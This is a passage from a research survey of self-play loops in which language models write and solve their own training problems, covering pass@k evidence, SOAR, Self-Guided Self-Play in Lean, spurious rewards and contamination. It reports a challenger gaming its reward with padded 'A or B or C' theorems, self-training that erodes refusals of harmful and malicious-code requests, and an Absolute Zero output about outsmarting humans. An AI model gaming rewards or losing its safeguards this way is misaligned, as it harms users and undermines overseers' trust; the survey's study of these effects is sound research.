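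The theory also can't describe a collapse, because in its equations uncertainty never rises and lower uncertainty counts as progress. A model that has collapsed into answering 0 to everything is extremely certain, so the theory would count its collapse as progress. Sun and colleagues found that uncertainty usually fell as accuracy rose, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, both fell after several epochs. They suspect that the model was selecting wrong answers it was confident in.

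The remedy for the plateau could be better judgement of answers or new material, depending on which explanation is right. The filtered Python run with ground truth in both rewards partly tests this. Python graded the answers as reliably at the end as at the beginning, yet the solver stopped improving once suitable new tasks ran out. A shortage of new material therefore explains that plateau better than a closing gap does. In a loop like R-Zero, which has no outside check, both problems could occur at once.

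## Whether the loop can teach skills the model lacks

Even when a loop is working well, a rising score can reflect a gain in reliability or a gain in reach. Reliability improves if, for example, training raises the solver's chance of success on a problem from 30% to 90%. The average score goes up, but pass@64 was already almost 100% and stays there. Reach improves if training raises the chance from 0.01% to 30%. Pass@64 then goes from under 1% to almost 100%, because the solver can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

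A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however small, so no answer is strictly impossible for it. Whether a problem is out of reach therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets. Most experiments use a limit between 128 and 1,024 attempts, and a problem counts as out of reach if the model fails all of them.

### Why hard problems give almost no signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that a group of eight contains no success is

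$$0.99^8 \approx 0.92$$

so about 92% of the groups are useless for training. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| Chance of success per attempt | No success in 8 attempts | No success in 128 attempts | Average number of groups of eight until one has a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | under 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 92% | 28% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 88% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 1,250 |

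A rare success has a strong effect, but it may never come. Twenty passes over a training set, with eight attempts per problem each time, give 160 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, there is only about a 15% chance that any of them succeeds. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove that most existing methods can't learn from a question that the model always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning therefore provide no signal.

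These figures assume a fixed success rate, but training on other problems can raise it. A challenger might therefore help by writing easier problems that need some of the same steps, so that the solver could work its way up to the hard one.

### The case that training mostly sharpens existing ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against the idea that RLVR expands the range of problems a model can solve. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training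 run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the result, although a model can guess the right answer if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the untrained model rarely solved. They found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 school-level problems, and for five of six problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, though these samples are small.

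Training can also raise the whole pass@k curve, so the test isn't biased against training in general. A model trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting point at every number of attempts. This training differed in that the solutions came from outside the model.

Newer experiments have found the same for ordinary RLVR. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model 512 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems, before and after training. Pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 barely changed, going from 61.6% to 61.4%.

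Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the gain by having the untrained model write each solution and substituting the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the untrained model to start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the untrained model perform worse, so the trained model hadn't simply learned to use certain words more often.

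The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone, but the mixture's lead over the untrained model could be due to chance. This suggests that a model can get most of the benefit of RLVR without losing so much variety, although it doesn't show that training created new ways of reasoning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a result that also fits the sharpening view, but is a weaker test of it. On 29 school-level problems, a small Qwen model's single most likely answer was wrong before training and correct afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its attempts were correct 23.5% of the time on average, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

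The studies above trained models on existing problems, but in Absolute Zero the model writes its own. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) applied the pass@k test to this method, using coding models with three and seven billion parameters on two programming benchmarks and AIME problems. Again the trained models did better with few attempts and the untrained ones with many, but the untrained models' lead was not statistically significant. The results therefore give no evidence that training widened the range of problems the models can solve, and no firm evidence that it narrowed that range. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of tasks may help the model keep its outputs varied.

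According to one formal argument, the loop can't go beyond the original model because training can't give probability to a solution that had none. The argument is valid but matters little in practice, since a language model gives no solution a probability of exactly zero. The practical limit depends on whether a solution is probable enough to turn up during training.

### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

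Pass@k is an average over problems, so it can fall even while the model learns to solve new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a solver gets a problem right once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is almost 1. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can hurt its performance on other problems.

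In one experiment, a Qwen mathematics model trained for 20 passes over the MATH problems. From the fifth pass to the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems the untrained model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems became unsolvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the losses to problems the original model rarely solves.

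Some of this movement must be chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the problem could easily look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next. Chen, Zheng and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above the untrained model's. With GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from those failed attempts, but their method gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, which presumably still pushes the model away from its usual mistakes.

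Another reply is that most training runs are too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that prolonged training produced strategies that the original model didn't find even with extensive sampling. However, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and that the model then stagnated or got worse.

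*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of training that extends what a model can do. Sun and colleagues adapted a computer game in which the player builds a machine to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts only tapes containing a particular sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen solutions during its earlier training.

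Before training, a Qwen model with four billion parameters solved none of a set of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO training made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, rewarding each program by the share of test cases it passed. Complete solutions were still very rare, but there were enough to continue training with a reward only for complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

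Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solved before training. But it relied on test cases that measure partial progress, which most mathematics problems don't have. The gains also carried over less well to new problems that required a different kind of idea.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show how a new strategy can develop from old ones. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew all of its training data. In this language, one rule replaces *ae* with *c*, and another replaces *bc* with *a*. The model must reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, but the hard strings need too many steps to fit.

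Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Training taught it to combine rules, for example by turning *bae* straight into *a*, which made many of the hard problems solvable within 16 attempts. A comparison method that only copied successful attempts also found shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, also learned from failed attempts, which discouraged the shortcuts common among them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits.

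Every new shortcut was a combination of rules the model had already learned. The length limit also made these problems harder. Sixty percent of the training problems were short enough to solve step by step, which gave the model a starting point.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving the component skills. This could work because errors compound across steps. If a solution needs ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole solution 0.6% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it completes the whole solution 35% of the time, so it can solve problems it almost always failed before.

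The two sides are therefore more compatible than they seem. RLVR on a fixed set of ordinary problems mostly makes a model more reliable, and it often reduces the number of problems the model can solve with many attempts. It can teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before when something rewards partial progress. In a challenger and solver loop, that reward would have to come from the easier problems, so the result depends on whether a challenger can learn to write the right ones.

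### Rewarding the challenger for the solver's progress

Most challengers earn reward for problems of a certain difficulty, whether or not the solver learns anything useful from them. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) instead reward the challenger for the solver's progress. Their system, SOAR, starts from real problems that the model failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. Half of these problems are for training and half for testing.

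The challenger and the solver both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The challenger writes sets of 64 questions with answers, but it never sees the hard problems. For each set $X$, a copy of the solver trains for ten short steps and then attempts a sample $Q$ of the hard training problems. The challenger's reward is the change in accuracy:

$$R(X) = \mathrm{Acc}(S_X, Q) - \mathrm{Acc}(S, Q)$$

Here $S$ is the solver before training on the set and $S_X$ is the solver afterwards. If the solver solved one of 64 hard problems before training and three afterwards, the reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. Because the differences are so small, Sundaram and colleagues average the reward over several solvers trained on the same set. When the average reward over recent steps exceeds 0.01, the improved solver becomes the new starting point, so the challenger has to find questions that help a slightly better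 solver.

To test the questions, they trained a new solver on the 128 to 256 questions that had produced these improvements, along with the hard training problems. The table shows pass@32 on the hard MATH problems held out for testing.

| Training | Pass@32 on hard MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% |
| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts | 12.4% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's questions | 18.9% |

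On hard problems from HARP, another collection of competition problems, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points. They also helped on a third collection that SOAR hadn't used to train the challenger. For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained a solver on the hard problems together with the full MATH training set of 6,750 problems. The improvement from SOAR's questions was about 75% as large on MATH and 50% as large on HARP.

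The results are good evidence that a model can write useful practice problems for tasks it can't yet do. The trained challenger was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, so writing useful questions seems to be a separate ability. It's less clear how much training expanded the range of problems the solver can solve. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the original model could probably have solved some of the hard problems with more attempts. Sundaram and colleagues measured only up to 32 attempts, so their results can't show whether the original model would have solved the same problems in a thousand.

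SOAR also takes a lot of compute, because it trains several solvers for every update to the challenger. The comparison with four times as many attempts doesn't account for all of that compute. The system needs hard problems with known answers, so it still depends on outside data. The experiments used one small model.

### Wrong answers and well-posed questions

SOAR doesn't check the challenger's answers. Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate the questions that had helped the solver, and it rated 63% as well posed but only 32.8% as having a fully correct solution. Questions from a challenger with the usual reward for moderate difficulty had correct solutions more often, at 55%, but helped the solver less.

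The SOAR paper concludes that when a solver is stuck, the structure of a question matters more than a correct answer. This is plausible, because working through a sensible problem can exercise useful steps even if the solver is rewarded for a wrong answer. But SOAR's questions were also more varied than those from a challenger rewarded for difficulty. By one measure, 128 questions from the challenger rewarded for difficulty contained about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 for SOAR's challenger on MATH and 35 for an untrained one. Variety could explain the difference in results, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless.

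The result also fits R-Zero's longer runs, where bad questions and labels coincided with a decline. SOAR's solver trains only briefly on the generated questions and also trains on real problems with correct answers, which probably limits the damage. The reward for progress gives more protection, because a set of questions that makes the solver worse lowers the challenger's reward. One of three challengers rewarded for difficulty produced questions from which solvers learned little or nothing.

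### Self-Guided Self-Play

SOAR shows that generated questions can help a stuck solver over a short period. Bailey and colleagues tried to sustain the improvement for much longer. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), works on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to university mathematics. They had removed problems that other provers solved easily and as many false statements as they could detect.

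Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that had already had extensive training in Lean, take the roles of challenger, solver and Guide. In each round:

1. The challenger gets each target problem that the solver hasn't yet solved and writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement.
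4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The challenger trains on its own reward.

The challenger's reward multiplies a score for difficulty by the Guide's score:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the solver's pass rate on the new theorem is $s$, then $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the round. The Guide's score is

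$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets no reward. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, which the system rescales against the other theorems in the round.

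Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with a baseline, the best of three ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which trained on the same targets without generated problems. They measured the share of targets each system solved at least once, and fitted a curve to estimate where that share would level off. The estimated limit was 7% higher for SGS than for the baseline. SGS passed the baseline's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds, so its advantage doesn't depend only on running for longer.

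The baseline failed to solve 1,346 of the problems in 4 million attempts. SGS solved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts. This probably overstates the gap, because SGS had twice as many attempts and the baseline scores zero on this set by definition. A second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few. But SGS made steady progress on the set from the beginning, and it beat simply taking more samples from the original model. These results are reasonable evidence that SGS expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

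SGS also solved more targets than a version of the prover with 671 billion parameters, but that comparison is much less informative because the larger model had four attempts at each problem, while SGS had around 1,600 over 200 rounds.

### How the theorems degenerated when Lean checked every proof

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of SGS to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Targets solved | What happened to the new theorems |
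|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Highest, with an estimated limit of 67.1% | They stayed close to the targets in length and form |
| No Guide | Estimated limit of 65.5% | They became long and convoluted |
| Frozen challenger, no Guide | Fewer than without the Guide, more than the baseline | The solver ran out of useful ones |
| No target problems, no Guide | No more than the baseline | Many were suitably difficult but useless for the targets |

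Showing the challenger a target made the largest difference. Without one, the challenger still wrote plenty of theorems of the right difficulty, but training on them didn't help the solver with the targets, so difficulty alone is evidently a poor measure of how useful a theorem is for training.

The version without the Guide is the clearest case of questions getting worse even when answers are checked exactly. Lean accepted only valid proofs, so the solver never trained on a wrong one. But after about 4 million attempts, the challenger began to write theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Their share rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long. Many more of the new theorems were suitable for training, yet the solver made slower progress on the targets.

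A statement of this kind is true if any one of its parts is true, so the challenger can make it harder by adding irrelevant parts. The solver may then learn to search through them instead of learning the mathematics it needs. Neither Lean's check nor a filter that requires a definite answer can prevent this.

The benefit of the Guide is less certain than the change in the theorems. The estimated limits differ by 1.6 points, and the estimate for SGS varied by about 1.1 points when Bailey and colleagues refitted it to random halves of the data. But SGS was ahead at every point in training, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

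The Guide also depended on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the theorems, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. Under the final instructions, conclusions with several unrelated alternatives earn no reward, so it isn't surprising that these stayed rare. The experiment shows that a model can apply this kind of standard consistently, but not that it would have found the problem without help.

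### Keeping the solver's attempts varied

The challenger can earn a reward only if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the loop is vulnerable to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it falls too far, the solver gives nearly the same answer every time.

Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and its pass rates moved towards 0 and 1. Since $R_{\text{solve}}$ is zero at both ends, the challenger had almost nothing to learn from. SGS then solved about as many targets as CISPO without a challenger.

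The usual SGS update avoids this by ignoring problems that the solver gets right more than half the time. Entropy stayed stable, and the challenger could keep finding theorems of intermediate difficulty. Bailey and colleagues think the generated theorems also helped keep the solver's attempts varied. They don't rule out methods like CISPO, but expect them to need something extra, such as a reward for entropy.

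Chae and colleagues found that entropy also collapses in Absolute Zero, where one model plays both challenger and solver. It fell more slowly when they stopped training the model as a challenger, probably because each role adds its own updates to the same model. The model kept more entropy as challenger than as solver.

Low entropy explains only part of the loss of reach. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random, until its entropy matched the original model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the original's.

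### AlphaProof's fixed problem generator

A simpler way to stop the challenger from degenerating is to keep it fixed. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, does this when it trains on variants of a hard problem it is trying to solve. Bailey and colleagues describe AlphaProof's challenger as a fixed Gemini model.

Their frozen challenger imitates this approach, and it did better than the baseline, reinforcement learning without generated problems. But the solver soon learned to prove most of the theorems the challenger could write, so fewer of them were useful and training became increasingly like the baseline. A trained challenger stayed useful for longer, even without the Guide and despite its convoluted theorems.

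Even so, AlphaProof might not have done better with a trained challenger. Bailey and colleagues froze a seven-billion-parameter model that followed instructions poorly, and a large general model could probably write a much wider range of variants. AlphaProof also uses its variants to solve a particular problem, so they may only need to stay useful until it finds a proof.

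## How gains are measured and what the tests miss

Researchers usually measure what a loop has achieved by comparing benchmark scores from before and after training. A score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the challenger. The model may have learned the expected answer format, for example, or benefited from having any extra practice at all. To show that the loop itself caused the gain, an experiment needs:

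- a run with an untrained challenger, to show whether training the challenger matters
- a run on problems that people wrote, since these are what the loop is supposed to replace
- equal compute for each run
- several repeats with different random seeds
- enough iterations to go past the peak
- test problems that the base model can't have seen before

R-Zero is a useful case because it includes the first two comparisons and runs some models past their peak. However, it doesn't match compute between runs or report the spread over repeated runs.

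### R-Zero's scores by benchmark

The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B-Base in the February 2026 version of the paper by Huang and colleagues.

| Test | Before training | Untrained challenger | R-Zero | Human-labelled problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 45.70 | 45.00 | 57.27 | 57.97 |
| Minerva | 38.24 | 45.22 | 52.94 | 55.15 |
| MATH-500 | 68.20 | 72.80 | 79.60 | 80.80 |
| GSM8K | 87.79 | 87.87 | 92.12 | 92.04 |
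| OlympiadBench | 41.04 | 41.19 | 44.59 | 48.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.30 | 10.20 | 9.60 | 9.58 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.70 | 12.80 | 13.40 | 10.31 |
| Average | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 | 50.55 |

R-Zero gained 7.36 points with the 4B model, of which an untrained challenger provided 2.44. (The abstract reports a gain of 6.49, based on a final average of 49.07 that appears elsewhere in the paper.) For Qwen3-8B-Base, the untrained challenger provided 3.46 of 5.08 points, so training the challenger added only 1.62. For the two OctoThinker models, the untrained challenger provided roughly 30% of the gain, similar to its share for the 4B model.

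The general reasoning tests don't show a consistent pattern either. The untrained challenger accounted for 9.60 of the 11.30 points that OctoThinker-8B gained, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 0.69. With one run per model, it's hard to know how much of this variation is due to chance.

The AIME scores need particular care because each year's test has only 30 problems. The 4B model fell from 10.30 to 9.60 on the 2025 test but doubled its score on the 2024 one. Huang and colleagues made 32 attempts at each problem, or 960 per test, so the fall amounts to about seven attempts. Randomness in the attempts gives a score near 10% a standard error of at most

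$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{960}} \approx 0.0097$$

or about one point. The fall could therefore easily be chance, while the 6.7-point rise on the 2024 test is too large to come from random attempts alone.

But extra attempts don't make up for having so few problems. Suppose the whole rise came from two problems that the model never solved before training and always solved afterwards. The changes across the 30 problems would have a standard deviation of 0.25, and their average would have a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{30}$, or 4.6 points. The gain on problems of this kind would be 6.7 points, plus or minus about 9. A gain spread evenly over many problems would be more certain, but the paper doesn't break the scores down by problem. Also, the untrained challenger produced 6.1 of the 6.7 points, so these tests provide almost no evidence that training the challenger helps with very hard problems.

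### The comparison with human-labelled data

By the table's averages, R-Zero, which uses no human problems, scored 0.62 points below training on human-labelled problems, which reached 50.55. A chart in the same paper puts the human-labelled run at 48.99 and gives 50.55 as the score of a model that had one iteration of R-Zero before training on the human labels, so one of the two results is probably mislabelled. If the chart is right, R-Zero did slightly better than training on human data.

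Counting compute makes the comparison less favourable. In each iteration, the R-Zero solver makes 80,000 attempts to label and filter the challenger's questions, a step that training on labelled problems doesn't need. Huang and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of data, but the average score was 51.03, only half a point above the table's figure for human data alone.

Starting scores can be more uncertain than any of these differences. The untrained 4B model scores 50.58 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, in one of the paper's tables and 37.38 in another. R-Zero's score is 55.47 in both tables, so the gain is either 4.89 or 18.09 points.

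A difference in prompting could produce a gap like this. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that using the official chat format for questions substantially lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models before RLVR. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR on one of these models only restored the score it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

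Another of R-Zero's experiments suggests that part of the gain comes from general practice. Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write mathematics problems, so the challenger could also write questions about common sense and logic. The 4B model's mathematics average barely changed, going from 49.93 to 49.61, and the 8B model's rose slightly, from 53.72 to 54.26. The gain evidently doesn't depend much on the instruction, though the challenger may still have written many mathematics problems without it.

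### Gains from random rewards

The strongest reason for caution about gains on Qwen models comes from an experiment with meaningless rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual check with a coin toss, so each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points. They tried several other rewards too:

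| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

This matters for loops that use pseudo-labels because, on this model and test, rewarding the most common answer added only 5.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require any information from the votes.

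Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. The effect was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data. On that test, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao, Li and colleagues suspect that the gains from random rewards come from GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards could therefore still reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, these answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared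 with 28.0% for the others.

The switch to code can explain only about half of the 21.4-point gain. With 65% of answers using code, the two accuracies give an overall score of 49.4, which is where the model started. If every answer used code and accuracy stayed the same for each kind, the score would be 60.9, a gain of 11.5 points. The answers must also have become more accurate in some other way, such as through better formatting.

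### Whether the models had seen the test

Wu and colleagues think the main explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025 or from a test released in May 2025.

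Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random to test the effect of rewards without contamination. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. Their evidence for contamination is strong, but long arithmetic is quite different from competition mathematics, so random rewards could also have failed on the arithmetic because the model had no useful habit to reinforce.

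Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, which they say contamination alone can't explain. They calculate that GRPO's limit on updates has too small an effect to teach the model anything useful. They propose instead that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes made models worse.

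*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models gain more only because they produce better answers to reward. It compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general training and one from shortly afterwards, early in its training on more carefully chosen data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version still gained more: 13.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version, when the answers came from the later version. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

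However, the gains varied widely between runs. When the answers came from the earlier version, one of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across all 16 was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. This shows why a single run isn't enough. Random rewards can sometimes work on new problems, but Mao and colleagues didn't show that they work reliably.

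*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with random rewards as a control. R-Zero's tables include the OctoThinker models, which descend from Llama and gained two to three points in mathematics, compared with five to seven for the Qwen models. The tables don't include a random-reward control. An informative one would keep the challenger's questions but reward the solver at random.

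### Choosing when to stop

R-Zero's tables report every model after three iterations. The 4B model peaks at that point, but the 0.6B model peaks after one iteration, so someone using the loop can't rely on a fixed number. The number of iterations also affects the benefit of running R-Zero before training on human labels, which was 2.35 points after two iterations but only 0.63 after three.

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also makes a loop look better than it is. If four checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about one point too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

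Both sets need correct answers, and the number required isn't trivial. Suppose the solver makes one attempt at each problem, and a share $d$ of the problems change between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next. For a fall of $\Delta$ in accuracy to be twice its standard error, the set needs about

$$n \approx \frac{4d}{\Delta^2}$$

problems. With $d = 0.15$ and a fall of 2.55 points, like the 4B model's in its fourth iteration, this comes to roughly 920. More attempts at each problem would reduce the number somewhat. At that size, it would be reasonable to ask whether the labelled problems would be more useful for training.

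Signals that don't need labels have a mixed record. Wang and colleagues ran an R-Zero loop for 15 rounds and tracked the variance of the rewards, the model's entropy and two measures of variety in wording. All four fluctuated, but none predicted the decline. Their own measure of how much new material each round contains worked better, but they needed labelled problems to show this.

### Safety after self-training

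Benchmarks in mathematics and code don't measure whether a model has become more likely to help with harmful requests. Early concern about this came partly from *Absolute Zero*, which reported an output from the Llama model about outsmarting humans. One strange output is weak evidence about how a model will behave, but later studies measured the effect of self-training on safety more directly.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the general and coding versions of the published Absolute Zero models, each at 7 and 14 billion parameters. They sent each model harmful requests from several standard collections, and another model judged whether the replies were safe. Every model gave fewer safe replies than it had before self-training. When they ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps, safety declined gradually throughout the run, although the training tasks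 contained nothing explicitly harmful.

The starting models hadn't been through ordinary safety training, which weakens this evidence. An untrained model may give a useless reply to a harmful request, and a judge would probably count that reply as safe. Some of the decline in measured safety could come from the model getting better at answering questions in general.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) avoid this problem by starting with three small models that already refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps, using either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, a method that combines majority votes with a reward for novelty. Refusal rates on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% with EVOL-RL.

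This is good evidence that self-training can weaken refusals, but it doesn't show that self-written problems are the cause. Other research has found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a training run of equal length on human-written problems, but the main comparisons in both papers are only between models before and after self-training.

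Repairing the damage afterwards seems difficult. Shao, Ren and colleagues gave the general 7B Absolute Zero model brief safety training, which raised its rate of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%. If they measured this on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests, the gain is 13 more safe replies, which could be chance.

Liu, Fu and Ho try to prevent the damage instead. They identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and add a penalty for changing them during training. Setting these features to zero in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, which supports the claim that the features matter. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% and the models gained about as much in capability as they did without it. The penalty may make models refuse more harmless requests, though they report keeping that rate below 18%. They give two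 values for the penalty's strength, 0.1 and 0.8, so it's unclear which produced the main results.

### How far the results apply

Most of the models in this research have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many come from the Qwen family. The largest model in the published loops described so far has 32 billion parameters and learned to plant and repair bugs. The strongest commercial models are probably much larger. Some methods worked differently even between four and eight billion parameters, so a finding about one small model may not hold for a large one.

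Shao, Ren and colleagues found that a larger model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, also became less safe after training on planning tasks in environments that a language model had generated. A coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code at first, but only 54.4% after it had built up a memory of strategies from earlier tasks. This shows that large models can lose safe behaviour while learning from their own experience, although it isn't a result about challenger and solver training, because the agent's weights never changed.

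Companies study these loops. R-Zero came largely from Tencent, and AlphaProof from Google DeepMind. It is much less clear how far the leading laboratories use self-generated tasks to train their commercial models. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders can observe this work only through what laboratories publish, so published research may miss the most advanced uses. They also cite an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of Claude's training problems another model wrote. Laboratories pay high prices for human-written tasks, which suggests that self-generated ones haven't fully replaced them.

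## Debate as a training game and the assumptions behind it

Challenger and solver loops work best when a computer can check the answers. Debate is meant for questions that no program can check, where the only available judge knows less than the model being trained. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two copies of a model to argue against each other in front of such a judge.

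### The rules

The basic version is a zero-sum game in which two players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which player gave the most true and useful information. In later versions, a generator gives the answer and a critic disputes it.

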